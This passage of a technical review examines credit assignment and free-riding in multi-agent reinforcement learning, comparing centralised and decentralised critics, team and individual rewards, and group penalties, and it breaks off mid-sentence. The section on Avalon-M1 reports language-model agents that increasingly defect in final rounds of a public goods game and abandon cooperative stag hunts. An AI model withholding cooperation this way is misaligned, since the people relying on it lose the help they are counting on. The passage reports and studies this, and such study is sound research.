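The noise can grow with the number of agents. In the contribution game with a team reward, contributing always adds 1 to the total. If every agent contributes half the time, the centralised critic's value for a contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.9 with four agents and about 3.2 with 41.

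When the partner's behaviour changes, the advantage shifts to the centralised critic. Suppose agent 2 now brings milk nine times in ten. Cereal is now worth 2.7 on average and pickles 0.1, but the decentralised critic still has its old estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 and needs new experience to correct them. The centralised critic's values for the four combinations are still right. In tasks with many steps, the centralised critic's estimates also go out of date, because future rewards depend on how everyone will act later, but Lyu and colleagues still expect it to adapt with less error than the decentralised critic.

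The choice is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance. A decentralised critic tends to give steadier updates than a centralised one, but bases them on more outdated values. An outdated critic could delay cooperation by undervaluing work with a partner that has recently become reliable. But it could equally overvalue work with a partner that has stopped helping, so the error does not consistently favour defection.

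### What the benchmarks found

Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on a wide range of team tasks, usually with 20 runs per method. Performance was similar on most tasks, including pursuing prey, pushing small boxes and merging traffic. Where results clearly differed, the decentralised critics usually did better.

In Dec-Tiger, both agents earn the highest reward, 20, by opening the treasure door at the same moment, and they lose 100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a predetermined door at the first step. This avoided the large penalty but meant they could not reliably find the treasure. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the noisy updates, which made the agents' behaviour too changeable for either to rely on the other. Agents with the centralised critic thus retreated to a safer action, as one might have expected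 agents with separate critics to do.

Cleaner, a maze task, produced a similar result. Its two agents earn rewards for visiting new places and do best by splitting up, but with a centralised critic both took the longer path and ignored the shorter one. In three navigation tasks, decentralised critics reliably found the best solution, while some runs with a centralised critic did not. Centralised critics also fell behind at catching a moving target as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

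StarCraft, where independent PPO first appeared, was for some years the best-known testing ground for comparing centralised and decentralised critics. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. MAPPO, its multi-agent version with a centralised critic, later became a standard method on the same tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested simpler actor-critic methods on StarCraft and found that the two kinds of critic performed about equally.

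The 2024 paper also reports no significant gap on most tasks. Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralised critics as the default where centralised training is difficult or impossible. Some methods, such as COMA, still depend on centralised critics.

### Selfish returns from a centralised critic

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding comparison with individual rewards in *MAPPO-LCR*. Their public goods game has 40,000 agents on a 200-by-200 grid. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. An agent either contributes one unit to the pool of each of its groups or contributes nothing. Each pool is multiplied by an enhancement factor $r$ and split equally among the group's five members.

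Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by $r/5 - 1$ in each group, so over all five groups the change is

$$5\left(\frac{r}{5} - 1\right) = r - 5.$$

An agent therefore gains from contributing only if $r$ is above 5. The population as a whole gains whenever $r$ is above 1, so the game is a social dilemma when $r$ is between 1 and 5.

Yang and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO and with MAPPO, running each method 50 times for every value of $r$. MAPPO's critic takes the choices of all agents on the grid as input. With both methods, the agents learned to defect when $r$ was below 5 and to contribute when it was above 5. At 5, where an agent's choice doesn't affect its own payoff, an average of 42.5% of MAPPO agents contributed. Independent PPO also produced a mixture of contributors and defectors at 5, with more variation between runs.

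Yang and colleagues present this smaller variation as an advantage of the centralised critic, and it may be one. But the critic did not change the factor at which cooperation begins. If the agents had learned from the population's average payoff, contributing would have raised their reward at any factor above 1. Agents that pursue their own payoffs would be expected to switch to cooperation at 5, however much information their critic has.

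Other learning settings did have an effect. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, to encourage exploration. When Yang and colleagues gave this bonus a weight above 0.01, some agents contributed even at factors below 5. Part of this was random behaviour, and above 5 the same bonus slowed the move to full cooperation. Results also varied with the learning rule. At a factor of 4.4, MAPPO agents all defected, Q-learners divided almost evenly, and about 76% of agents contributed under a rule that made them imitate more successful neighbours.

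Yang and colleagues then changed the reward. They added a local cooperation reward equal to $\zeta N / 4$, where $N$ is the number of contributors in the group centred on the agent, including the agent itself, and $\zeta$ sets the strength. Contributing raises $N$ by one, so it now changes the agent's own reward by

$$r - 5 + \frac{\zeta}{4}.$$

With $\zeta = 3$, the strength used in most of the experiments, contributing should be the better choice for an agent when the factor is above 4.25. In the experiments, all agents defected at 4.3 and all contributed at 4.4. The switch came at a slightly higher factor than predicted, but it had moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. Removing the dilemma entirely would take a $\zeta$ of 16, and Yang and colleagues warn that the added term overwhelms the original payoffs well below that value.

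Some versions of MAPPO make the private returns easier to see. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the power sector and the European carbon market, uses a critic that takes in all the agents' observations and has a separate output for each agent's value. MADDPG also combines shared information with separate predictions, but it uses a separate network for each agent.

A centralised critic also doesn't account for what the partner will learn next, because it takes in only what the partner is doing now. LOLA agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because they did account for their partner's learning.

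### Two studies that seem to blame the critic

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a very large gap in favour of a centralised critic. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, a version of the cooperative navigation task described earlier. After 5,000 episodes, MAPPO scored an average of 1.92 and independent PPO scored -23.19. A third method, in which each agent also learned an extra reward signal for itself, scored -24.20. Akella concludes that tasks requiring close coordination need centralised training.

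Independent PPO agents, however, covered more landmarks, with an average of 0.96 of the three compared with 0.27 for MAPPO agents. Akella suggests that MAPPO learned to reduce the total distance to the landmarks instead of greedily covering them. But these distances are smallest when the agents are standing on landmarks, so a team that had mastered the task should score well on both measures.

Several other features make the gap hard to interpret:

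- The study used one task and three random seeds, or separate training runs.
- MAPPO's scores at the start of training ranged from about -20 to +19, so differences about one and a half times as large as the reported gap existed before the agents had learned anything.
- MAPPO had a higher learning rate and made more passes over each batch of experience.
- Akella gives the difference between MAPPO and independent PPO as 2.76 standard deviations, but the published means and deviations imply about 27.

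The result also conflicts with findings from Lyu and colleagues' navigation tasks, where decentralised critics were more reliable. Even if the gap is real, it does not show that agents defected, because Akella did not test whether any agent gained by failing to help. The agents could equally have failed to learn, as the listeners did in Lowe and colleagues' speaker-and-listener experiment.

In *Quantum Frog*, Mankarious (2026) makes a comparison that changes the reward and the critic together. Two frogs must cross an 8-by-8 grid of traffic that moves only when they act. A frog receives 100 for reaching the far side and -100 for hitting a car, along with small rewards and penalties for each step. The round succeeds only if both frogs cross, and a collision by either one ends it.

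Mankarious first trained each frog separately with a deep Q-network and its own reward. With one car on the grid, both frogs crossed in 43.0% of test rounds. MAPPO frogs, which received the sum of both rewards, succeeded in 75.0%, and the average round fell from about 90 steps to six. With two cars, the success rates were 24.4% for the separately trained frogs and 58.5% for the MAPPO frogs.

The reward was only one of several differences. Mankarious trained the independent frogs for 200,000 steps with two slow cars, and the MAPPO frogs for 300,000 steps with four cars of mixed speeds. The learning algorithm also changed from Q-learning to PPO. The centralised critic is the least likely explanation, because each frog could already observe the whole grid and, as Mankarious acknowledges, the critic received the same observation. A separate critic for each frog, predicting the same team reward,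 would have had the same inputs and target.

It is also doubtful that the independent frogs defected. Their success rate with one car ranged from 10.5% to 79.0% across four training runs, and the best run slightly exceeded MAPPO's result. Frogs with individual rewards could therefore learn to cross together but did not do so reliably. In all four MAPPO runs, both frogs learned to move straight up, which frogs trained alone had also learned to do. Mankarious concludes that the main benefit of centralised training is reliability rather than the discovery of better strategies.

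Neither study separates the effect of the critic's inputs from the effects of everything else that changed. The comparisons by Lyu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues come closer, since each changes the critic while keeping the type of reward the same. Together they cover team rewards and individual rewards, and in both cases the reward determined whether agents benefited from cooperating.

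### One critic for the team and one for the agent

Some tasks give an agent a private goal as well as a shared one, and designers can assign a separate critic to each goal. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) studies four simulated bodyguards who protect a moving person in a crowd. The team reward depends on how well their formation shields the person. Each bodyguard also loses a point whenever its distance from that person falls outside a set range.

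The usual approach combines the two rewards into one number, $\alpha r_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha) r_{\text{own}}$, and trains a critic to predict it. Sheikh and Bölöni argue that this makes training unstable, especially when one reward is rare and the other frequent, and that finding a good $\alpha$ takes time. Their method, DE-MADDPG, uses two critics. All the bodyguards share a centralised critic that predicts the team reward, and each also has a decentralised critic that predicts its own. The actor then follows the sum of the two slopes:

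$$\nabla J_i = \nabla J_{\text{team}} + \nabla J_{\text{own},i}.$$

If both critics are accurate, this is the same direction as training on $r_{\text{team}} + r_{\text{own}}$. The method removes $\alpha$ by giving the two rewards equal weight, so the result depends on the scale of each. In the contribution game, the group total has a slope of 1 and the agent's own reward a slope of -0.5, so an agent trained this way would learn to contribute. If the designers instead used the group's average payoff as the team reward, its slope would be only 0.25, the sum would be -0.25, and the agent would learn to keep its unit.

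Separate critics can improve the learning itself, because each predicts a simpler quantity. Sheikh and Bölöni tested the method in four settings with eight random seeds. They also tried it with two additions from single-agent learning, one that counteracts over-optimistic estimates and one that replays informative experiences more often. The table gives the average team return, where values closer to zero mean better protection.

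| Setting | MADDPG | Two critics | Two critics with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | -7.59 | -6.27 | -4.87 |
| Random landmarks | -7.67 | -6.34 | -4.43 |
| Street | -3.43 | -2.66 | -2.13 |
| Single attacker | -0.12 | -0.07 | -0.07 |

The improvement of at least 50% that Sheikh and Bölöni claim comes from the version with both additions. In the three harder settings, the two critics alone account for about two-fifths to three-fifths of the gain. They also helped the bodyguards keep the right distance there. In the shopping mall, for example, the return from the individual reward improved from -1.44 to -0.30, but with a single attacker it fell from -0.20 to -0.31. Sharing the team critic also reduces the number of parameters, since MADDPG's separate centralised critics require many more as the team grows.

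Agents can learn a critic for the team reward without centralised training. In *Decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning based on best-response policies*, Gabler and Wollherr (2024) give each robot one critic for the joint task and another for its own costs, and each robot learns separately. They argue that real robots, unlike simulated ones, usually cannot access one another's policies during training. The value of the joint task still depends on what the other robots do, so each robot models how they will respond to its action. They report that the method outperformed existing ones in a simulated task with rare rewards.

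## Why a team reward can still produce free-riding

A team reward removes the motive to defect, but each agent's reward then varies with every agent's choices. How much this hinders learning depends on the size of the group.

### How much noise the teammates add

In the contribution game, each contribution adds 1 to the group's total, however many agents play. Suppose that $n$ agents each receive this total and that each contributes half the time, at random. Agent 1's own choice shifts its reward by 1. Each of the other $n-1$ agents adds either 0 or 1, which has a variance of 1/4, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of

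$$\sigma = 0.5\sqrt{n-1}.$$

This is 0.87 for 4 agents and 5 for 101. In the larger group, an agent's own effect is a fifth of the usual variation from one round to the next.

To learn whether contributing helps, an agent in effect compares its average reward in rounds when it contributed with its average in rounds when it kept its unit. After $m$ rounds, half of each type, the standard error of this comparison is

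$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{m}}.$$

The true difference is 1. The agent needs $m = 4(n-1)$ rounds for this difference to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. The number of rounds needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

| Agents | Effect of own choice | Noise from the others | Rounds needed | Updates in the wrong direction |
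|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 12 | 13% |
| 11 | 1 | 1.58 | 40 | 38% |
| 101 | 1 | 5 | 400 | 46% |

The last column assumes an ordinary critic, which predicts the average total without information about what the teammates will do in a particular round. With four agents, it predicts 2. If agent 1 contributes while the other three keep their units, the reward is 1. Because this is below the prediction, training makes agent 1 less likely to contribute, even though the total would have been 0 if it had kept its unit. With 101 agents, almost half of all updates make an agent less likely to contribute, so learning to contribute depends on the small majority that make it more likely.

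Centralising the critic does not remove this noise unless the method also subtracts the teammates' part, as COMA does.

As the group grows, agents learn faster from individual rewards than from a team reward. If the rules still double each contribution and split the pool equally among 101 agents, contributing lowers an agent's own reward by 0.98, while the others' choices add noise of only about 0.1. An agent can learn to keep its unit within a handful of rounds, whereas learning to contribute from the team reward takes hundreds. The four-agent game has no such gap, because a contribution changes the individual reward by half as much as the team reward, and the noise is also half as large.

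Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, describe credit assignment in the same way, as a signal-to-noise ratio that falls as the team grows. They consider agents whose rewards the environment records separately but which all aim to maximise the sum. Agent $i$'s policy update is then

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\sum_{j}\big(Q_j - b_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

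where $s$ is the information available to agent $i$, $Q_j$ is agent $j$'s expected future reward, and $b_{ij}$ is a baseline that does not depend on agent $i$'s action. Every teammate adds a term to the sum, and every term adds noise, even if agent $i$ has no influence on that teammate's reward.

Freed and colleagues prove that an agent's update stays unbiased when it leaves out the rewards of teammates the agent does not affect. In their factory example, one robot places wheels on a conveyor belt, another places car bodies, and a third assembles the cars. The first two do not affect each other's rewards, so each can ignore the other's reward, but both must account for the assembler's. A learned critic estimates which agents affect which others at each moment. Freed and colleagues report that this method lowered the variance of the updates and made learning faster and more stable than with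 an ordinary actor-critic method.

The agents were still maximising the group's total, so this result supports the view that noise had been slowing them down. However, the method would not help in the contribution game if the environment recorded payoffs, because each contribution changes every agent's payoff.

### How an agent becomes lazy

The updates in the contribution game are noisy, but on average they still push every agent towards contributing, so noise alone does not favour idleness. Early in training, however, chance can push one agent towards keeping its unit, and the agent then has little experience from which to correct the mistake.

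If an agent contributes with probability $p$, the number of rounds it needs to detect the benefit is proportional to $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. At $p = 0.02$, it needs about 13 times as many rounds as at $p = 0.5$. With 101 agents, the 400 rounds become about 5,100 if the others still contribute at random. The noise from teammates shrinks once they settle on a fixed behaviour, so an idle agent may recover late in training.

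Under a team reward, an idle agent is still rewarded for its teammates' work. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, identify this as the source of laziness. They train simulated road users to make a self-driving car crash, to find weaknesses in its software. When the reward is shared, a vehicle far from the crash receives as much as the one that caused it.

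The effect is strongest while the teammates are improving. Suppose one of four agents almost always keeps its unit, the other three each contribute half the time, and the first agent's critic predicts a total of about 1.5. If the others begin to contribute 90% of the time, the total rises to about 2.7. Until the critic adjusts, each round in which the agent keeps its unit brings about 1.2 more than predicted, so training reinforces keeping it. Contributing would exceed the prediction by even more, but the agent does it too rarely for training to reinforce it much.

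An agent may also become idle because its early attempts to help get in the way. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field's difficulties, once one agent has learned something useful, a second may stop exploring because its exploration harms the first agent's performance. This problem does not arise in the contribution game, where contributing never lowers the total. It requires a task in which clumsy help is worse than none, such as two robots working in a narrow corridor. As in a coordination failure, the idle agent would lose reward by starting to help, even though skilled help would benefit the team.

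Du and colleagues add that agents struggle to distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. Agents that can observe only part of what their teammates do find it even harder to work out how those teammates affect the shared reward.

A good team score can hide free-riding. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) observe in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* that a team may solve a task without every agent learning to cooperate. If two agents are enough for a job, a third can idle without lowering the team's reward, so it has no incentive to change.

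Pina and colleagues' *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes testing for a causal link between what an agent observes and the reward the team receives. In the later paper, Pina and colleagues use such tests to penalise lazy agents, and report that this improved the team's performance and the abilities of individual agents. This would be expected if the agents had lacked information about their own effect, though the penalty also reduces the reward for idling.

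None of this makes team rewards unworkable, and independent PPO learned StarCraft tasks from a team reward alone.

### Hidden gifts

Credit assignment is harder when an agent cannot see the act that helped it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a small task for studying this problem. The task is named after Manitokan, a practice in which Indigenous nations of the North American plains left goods at effigies for others to use.

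Two agents move around a grid that has one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent receives 0.5 for opening its door, and each agent receives a further 1 if both doors are open. To earn this collective reward, the first agent must use the key and then drop it for the second. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

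| What the first agent to find the key does | Its reward | Its partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens its door and holds on to the key | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opens its door and drops the key, and its partner then opens the other door | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Drops the key too early, and its partner uses it and holds on to it | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent gains nothing by keeping the key after opening its door. Dropping it carries no penalty and can bring another reward of 1, so an agent that keeps the key is not defecting. Impatience cannot explain keeping it either, since even a heavily discounted reward is better than none. But dropping the key earns a reward only if the partner has learned to find it and open its own door, so early in training even a correctly timed drop usually earns nothing.

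Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, all with networks that could retain some memory of the episode:

- Independent PPO and a plain actor-critic method trained the agents separately.
- MAPPO and COMA used centralised critics.
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learned a value for each agent and combined these into a value for the team.
- MAVEN was designed to explore more widely, and SAF let the agents exchange learned messages.

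Each method ran with ten random seeds, using 32 parallel copies of the task for 10,000 episodes. Every method ended with a lower rate of collective success than agents that acted at random. With VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors but almost never gave up the key.

Malenfant and Richards suspect that shared value estimates made the problem worse, because the many episodes in which one agent earned nothing could outweigh the learning signal from the other. A single agent could learn to fetch the key and open a door, so the basic skill was not the obstacle.

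Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. Telling each agent which action it had just taken helped only the plain actor-critic agents, which now earned the collective reward far more often than random agents, while MAPPO, COMA and QMIX still failed.

This is good evidence that the successful agents had lacked a record of their own behaviour. They received a reward, but their input did not show that they had dropped the key earlier. The result does not explain why the other methods continued to fail. The successful agents had separate critics, but so did independent PPO, which did not learn the task. In the 2026 version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy may be partly responsible, but leave the question open.

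Success also fell when the two agents alternated moving first between episodes, and it almost disappeared when the first mover was chosen at random.

### A correction for the partner's learning

The plain actor-critic agents still varied widely in how often they succeeded. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the collective part of the reward. They split agent $i$'s expected return into two parts,

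$$J(\theta_i) = J_d(\theta_i) + J_c(\theta_i),$$

where $J_d$ comes from its own door and $J_c$ from the collective reward. Once agent $i$ has opened its door, $J_c$ depends on whether agent $j$ finds and uses the key. Agent $j$ is still learning, so the value of dropping the key keeps changing. An ordinary update takes no account of this.

The proposed correction adds a term to agent $j$'s update:

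$$\nabla_{\theta_j}\nabla_{\theta_i} J_c(\theta_i)\,\Psi_j, \qquad \Psi_j = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_j^c(a_j \mid o_j)\big]}.$$

The double gradient measures how a change in agent $j$'s policy alters the slope of the collective return for agent $i$. The factor $\Psi_j$ scales this by the log-probability of agent $j$'s action, given its observation $o_j$, at the end of a successful episode. The idea resembles LOLA. A simpler version of the correction, called self-correction, replaces the partner's policy and parameters with the agent's own. Malenfant and Richards justify this because both agents share the collective reward and have the same best policy.

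The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded. It also describes the denominator of $\Psi_j$ as an entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, but the denominator is the negative of the entropy. Support for the correction therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

In runs of 26,000 episodes, agents given their last action reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction. The correction made those rates steadier, and self-correction made them steadiest. Late in training, two versions of LOLA had median success rates similar to that of self-correction, but their results varied more.

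Unlike LOLA, self-correction does not need the partner's policy, but designers must be able to separate the collective reward from the individual one. All these experiments used two agents, and Malenfant and Richards expect the problem to become harder with more agents, because the collective reward would come longer after an agent drops the key.

### Language models with one collective reward

Teams of language models provide a much larger test of learning without individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different roles and contexts. The copies communicate through a message board and share files.

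For each attempt at a task, the training procedure adds up all the agents' rewards and compares the total with the average total over a group of 16 attempts at the same task. The difference determines the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces what the agents did. Every piece of text that any agent wrote during the attempt receives the same advantage, so a specialist that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. The procedure uses no critic, centralised or decentralised, so a critic cannot explain how these agents behave.

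Zarov and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K2.5, another language model, avoided this arrangement by training only the agent in charge and freezing the rest. Kimi's developers cited instability and the difficulty of telling which agents deserved credit. Other groups estimate each model's contribution by considering what the team would have achieved without it.

In Avalon-M1, the specialists share one set of weights, which limits the damage from noise. What one copy learns changes all of them, so no specialist has a separate policy that could become idle. The shared policy could still learn to contribute little in a particular role or situation.

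Zarov and colleagues also tried to discourage inactivity. They penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed and, in several environments, excluded attempts that earned no reward. A time limit gave agents a reason to work in parallel. Even so, they acknowledge that spreading a single advantage over long tasks and several agents makes updates noisy. They needed large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts per update.

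Over 200 steps, training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. The average covers organisations of different sizes and a single agent working alone. Specialists planned or offered help to a teammate in about 10% of team attempts at the start and nearly 60% towards the end. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

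These changes do not look like growing laziness, but Zarov and colleagues did not measure what each agent contributed to the result, so they cannot rule it out. The amount of code an organisation wrote grew with the number of specialists raised to the power 0.41. An organisation with eight specialists therefore wrote only about 2.3 times as much as an organisation with one, which could suggest idleness. But many tasks had a fixed specification, which leaves little extra to write. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended tasks, compared with 0.31 in tasks with a fixed answer or specification. The count of agents also left out the chief executive, whose own work may explain part of the shortfall.

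### Cooperation in games outside the training

At ten points during training, Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, the agents' average contribution rose to 81% of their endowment at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 50–53% by the end. The final level was about the same as at step 50, so the model lost a temporary gain in cooperation rather than declining steadily from the start.

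The agents contributed generously at the start of games at every stage of training, but in later versions of the model, contributions fell as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. Contributing in the final round cannot influence later rounds, so defection is most tempting then.

When Zarov and colleagues added a punishment stage, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training, so the model was still able to contribute. Its behaviour depended on whether failing to contribute was punished, which suggests defection more than confusion about credit assignment.

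The stag hunt showed the clearest downward trend. Eight agents each chose between hunting a stag, which succeeded only if at least six joined, and hunting a hare, which gave a certain reward of 4. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

If each agent had chosen stag independently 56% of the time, six or more would have joined in only about 24% of rounds, but the actual rate was 49%. This suggests that groups diverged, with some continuing to hunt stag together and others giving up after a failure. In the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues reproduce, agents give up on stag after noting that only four players chose it in the first round, and settle for the guaranteed hare.

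This is a coordination failure, and later versions focused in their reasoning on the risk that too few others would hunt stag. At step 50, 84% of agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, and from step 150 onwards 96–100% did. Openly self-interested language did not increase.

Other games did not show a general turn towards selfishness. In a shared fishery, agents asked for close to the sustainable amount throughout training, and the stock never collapsed. In a contest between two teams, agents cut their spending on harming the other side from 56% of tokens to about 2%, then raised it to 10–12%. But they kept most of the freed tokens or gave them to their own team, and the pool that benefited everyone never received more than 1%.

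Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation held up where the rules enforced it or the game rewarded it, and declined where it depended on trust. Training on a collective reward evidently did not teach the model to maximise the group's total in general, since it would then have contributed fully in the public goods game. In training, an agent's reward was always the organisation's reward, so the model never had to choose between the two.

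It is unclear whether the collective reward caused the declines. Zarov and colleagues did no comparison run with individual rewards, and they lacked the computing power for a matched run with a single agent. Other parts of the training could have contributed, such as the learning objective used in trading and some other environments. It was meant to make the agents more averse to risk, which might have made a guaranteed hare more attractive. Isolating the cause would take a second run with the same model, tasks and learning objectives, but with a separate reward for each agent.

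## When penalties fall on the whole group

Designers use group penalties when they can see that a team has failed but not which agent caused the failure. Such a penalty gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent's own choice changes the penalty it receives. The size of that change depends on the rule that sets the penalty.

### A fine unless everyone contributes

Suppose the designers of the four-agent contribution game add a fine $F$, which every agent pays unless all four contribute. An agent can prevent the fine only when the other three contribute. If each of them does so with probability $q$, contributing changes the agent's own payoff by

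$$-0.5 + F q^3.$$

When the others contribute half the time, $q^3$ is 1/8. With a fine of 2, the expected net gain from contributing rather than keeping is then -0.25, so agents still learn to keep their units, even though the fine is four times what an agent gains by keeping before any fine. With a fine of 5, the net gain is 0.125, and agents learn to contribute.

The starting point matters because the fine gives each agent less reason to contribute as the others contribute less. With a fine of 2, contributing is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 0.63. Agents that start at 0.5 contribute less and less, until nobody contributes and everyone pays the fine in every round. A fine of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.46, and a fine of 50 lowers it only to 0.22. If the others never contribute, no fine is large enough to make contributing worthwhile, because the agent pays it either way.

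Any fine above 0.5 makes contribution by all four agents a Nash equilibrium, but universal defection is also one. With a fine of 2, an agent that abandons full contribution drops from 1 to -0.5, and an agent that starts contributing alone drops from -2 to -2.5. By the two tests described earlier, the fine has turned defection into a coordination failure, though agents that keep their units look the same from outside as they would without the fine.

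Larger groups need a much larger group fine. With ten agents and the multiplier raised to 5, an agent still loses 0.5 by contributing. If each of the others contributes half the time, all nine contribute in an average of one round out of 512, so the fine must exceed 256. Each additional agent doubles this minimum. An individual fine, charged only to agents that keep their unit, works at any group size as long as it is above 0.5.

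A lower target would help contributions get started. Suppose the ten agents pay the fine unless at least six contribute. An agent's choice then decides whether the group is fined whenever exactly five of the other nine contribute, which happens in about a quarter of rounds, so a fine just above 2 is enough. But once six agents contribute reliably, the other four can free-ride, keeping their units without triggering the fine.

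Even when a group fine is large enough to make contributing worthwhile, agents can be slow to learn from it. In the four-agent game with a fine of 5, contributing raises an agent's average payoff by 0.125, but a contributor's payoff varies widely depending on whether the other three also contributed. By the standard used earlier for team rewards, an agent needs about 2,070 rounds to detect the benefit. An individual fine of 0.625 gives the same average benefit, which an agent can detect in about 190 rounds.

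### A fine for each missing contribution

Designers can instead charge the group for every unit that an agent keeps. Suppose each missing contribution brings a total fine of $f$, which all $n$ agents split equally. By contributing, an agent saves itself $f/n$, so its own payoff changes by

$$-0.5 + \frac{f}{n}.$$

A total fine of 3 gives +0.25 with four agents and -0.2 with ten, so agents learn to contribute in the smaller group and to defect in the larger one. The fine must exceed half the number of agents to work. This threshold grows much more slowly than the requirement above, which reached 256. The effect does not depend on how often the others contribute, so agents that defect at first can still learn to contribute.

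Splitting the fine among the agents weakens the incentive to contribute. If every agent instead pays the full $f$ for each missing contribution, contributing changes an agent's payoff by $-0.5 + f$, the same as under an individual fine. Each agent also pays for the others' missing contributions, which makes its rewards noisier but doesn't change this incentive.

| Rule | Effect of contributing on the agent's own payoff | Fine needed, 4 agents | Fine needed, 10 agents |
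|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent that keeps its unit pays $f$ | $-0.5 + f$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every agent pays $f$ for each missing contribution | $-0.5 + f$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All agents split $f$ for each missing contribution | $-0.5 + f/n$ | 2 | 5 |
| Every agent pays $F$ unless all contribute | $-0.5 + Fq^{n-1}$ | 4 | 256 |

The fine must exceed the amount shown, and the last row assumes that the others contribute half the time.

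### Holmström's case for group penalties

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the classic argument for group penalties in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered teams whose members can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort (Border 2004, *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the proof). He showed that if such a team always divides its whole output among its members, no rule for dividing it will lead them all to work as hard as is best for the team.

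The contribution game shows why. The pool pays out 8 when all four agents contribute and 6 when one keeps its unit. To deter that agent, the rule must cut its share by at least the 1 unit it saved. But nobody can tell which agent it was, so the rule must cut all four shares by at least 1, for a total of at least 4. The payout has fallen by only 2, so at least 2 more units would have to be taken out of the group.

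The same conflict arises when effort varies continuously. Let $x$ be the team's output, $a_i$ agent $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost of that effort to the agent, and $s_i(x)$ the agent's share of the output. The agent increases its effort until the last bit costs as much as it brings in:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

The team does best when the full gain in output equals the cost, $\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'(a_i)$. The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning each agent receives all of any extra output. But if the shares always add up to $x$, their slopes add up to 1, so the slopes cannot all equal 1 in a team of two or more.

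Holmström solved this by bringing in an outsider, whom economists call a budget-breaker. The members share the output if it reaches the efficient level; otherwise they receive nothing and the outsider keeps it. A Social Science Space article on Holmström's work suggests a venture capitalist for this role. Each member would lose its entire share by shirking, so working is its best choice as long as the others work too.

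Designers who train learning agents don't need an outsider, because rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to any particular total. A team reward already meets Holmström's condition, because each agent's reward rises by the full amount its effort adds. In the four-agent game, one contribution then adds 4 to the total reward.

Holmström's argument shows that full effort is an equilibrium, but not that learning agents will reach it. In the contribution game, a fine of just over 0.5 is enough to make full effort an equilibrium, but agents that start by contributing half the time need a fine above 4 to get there.

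Several other conditions limit the argument:

- The agents must care only about their average payoff. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that group penalties do not generally bring about efficient effort when agents dislike risk.
- Output must reflect effort closely, or the team will pay for bad luck. This is a problem for individual penalties too. Rauh (2018) notes that an employer who judges workers by their individual output will also punish those who have suffered a setback.
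- The right level of effort must be known. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of professional cycling, where only the rider knows how fit he is on a given day. A manager may then direct the whole team to support a leader who is unwell.
- The outsider must not interfere, although it gains whenever the team falls short.

Rasmusen also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low. The spared agent can receive what the others lose, so no money has to leave the team. Among risk-averse agents, this contract can achieve efficient effort in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the team. It would not help with ordinary learning agents, because they maximise their average reward. If the contribution game gave a pool of 6 to one agent at random, each would receive 1.5 on average, the same as from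 an equal split.

Better measurement can remove the need for an outsider. The paper *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with $m$ separate measures and agents that each choose $a(i)$ separate kinds of effort. It finds that a team can generally share out everything it produces and still work efficiently if, and only if,

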